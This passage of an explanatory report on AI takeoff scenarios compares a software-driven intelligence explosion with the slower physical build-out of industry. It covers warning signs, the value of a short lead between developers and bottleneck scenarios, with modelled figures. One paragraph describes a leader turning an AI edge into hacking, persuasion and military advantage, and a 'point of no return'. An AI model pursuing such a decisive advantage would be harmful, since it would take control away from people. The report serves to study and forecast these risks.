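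GDP would give almost no warning of a fast takeoff. Even if AI companies doubled their spending, the increase could look like an ordinary investment boom. The useful signs would come from inside the companies, such as what share of the research AI does, how long each generation of models takes to develop, and how the companies divide their computing power. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal programming had risen 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, outsiders can't tell how much of the research effort had changed, because the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

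After an intelligence explosion, AI would still have to start with the world's existing mines, factories and power stations. In Binder's model of the build-out, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If total output followed the same path, the takeoff would be slow in Christiano's sense, even if AI had gone from human level to far beyond it within months. Much better technology could shorten the build-out, but existing factories would have to make the first new machines. Evidence that physical growth starts gradually is therefore compatible with a very sudden change in AI.

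Industry would become important again once software stopped improving quickly. More chips would allow larger training runs and more copies of the AI, and robots would let it do physical work. Without robots, 80,000 Hours argues, AI labour would eventually become so plentiful that another chip would earn less than it cost. The intelligence explosion would then fade until the physical economy caught up. Power stations and chip plants could start further rounds of progress, but each would take much longer than a software update.

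A short lead in AI could be very valuable for a while. Suppose one developer is 4.5 months ahead of another with equally many chips, and neither can copy the other. At the start, the leader's software is twice as efficient as the other developer's. If both follow the 17-month path, it is about 22 times as efficient by the time the leader's progress is ten times as fast. With an r of 1.9, the leader reaches that speed sooner, and its software is then about 7 times as efficient.

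The same lead gives a much smaller advantage in factories. In the seeding model from the build-out calculation, a country two years ahead has only 13% more output when its rival begins. The leader's early advantage would therefore be in activities that need little new industry, such as hacking, persuasion and military planning. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace, and that rivals who expected this might threaten or attack it first. People could also pass the point of no return during this stage, while output still looked normal.

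The software gap might not last. If progress levels off at a limit that every developer eventually reaches, the follower gets there a few months after the leader, or sooner if models leak or methods are copied. The leader would have to use its advantage before the follower catches up to gain anything permanent from it, which is a reason for rivals to fear even a temporary lead.

### If bottlenecks slow both

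It is also possible that neither explosion happens for decades. In that case, AI research would speed up somewhat and then slow, because r is below 1, experiments need more chips, or people still have to do some of the work. The wider economy would also have weak links, so AI would earn too little to pay for ever-larger data centres. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of such a future, income growth is still only 2.5% a year in 2075.

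In the early years, short bursts of progress could lead researchers to think for a few months that an intelligence explosion had begun. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI may speed up some parts of its own development and not others. Suppose two necessary computing processes cost $50 million each, and AI makes one 100 times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, so overall efficiency almost doubles. After that, even unlimited improvement in the cheaper process would save only another $500,000.

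If economic growth stayed ordinary, people would have plenty of time to adapt to changes in jobs and income, but a narrow danger, such as AI that is superhuman at hacking, could still arise.

Industry and AI would still reinforce each other, but more slowly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of a fixed AI task by at least a factor of four each year, even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Businesses could then afford many uses of AI that are now too expensive, even if the best systems hardly improved. If this raised revenue enough to restart investment, a stalled takeoff could turn into a gradual one driven by output.

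The advantage from a given lead would tend to shrink. With an r of 0.8, a 4.5-month lead that starts as a twofold advantage falls to about 1.5-fold by the time the leader's software has become 32 times as efficient, because each new improvement takes the leader longer to find. In an economy growing by 3% a year, a two-year lead in output stays at 6%. A government that was ahead would have less to gain from rushing, unless it expected the bottlenecks to disappear soon.
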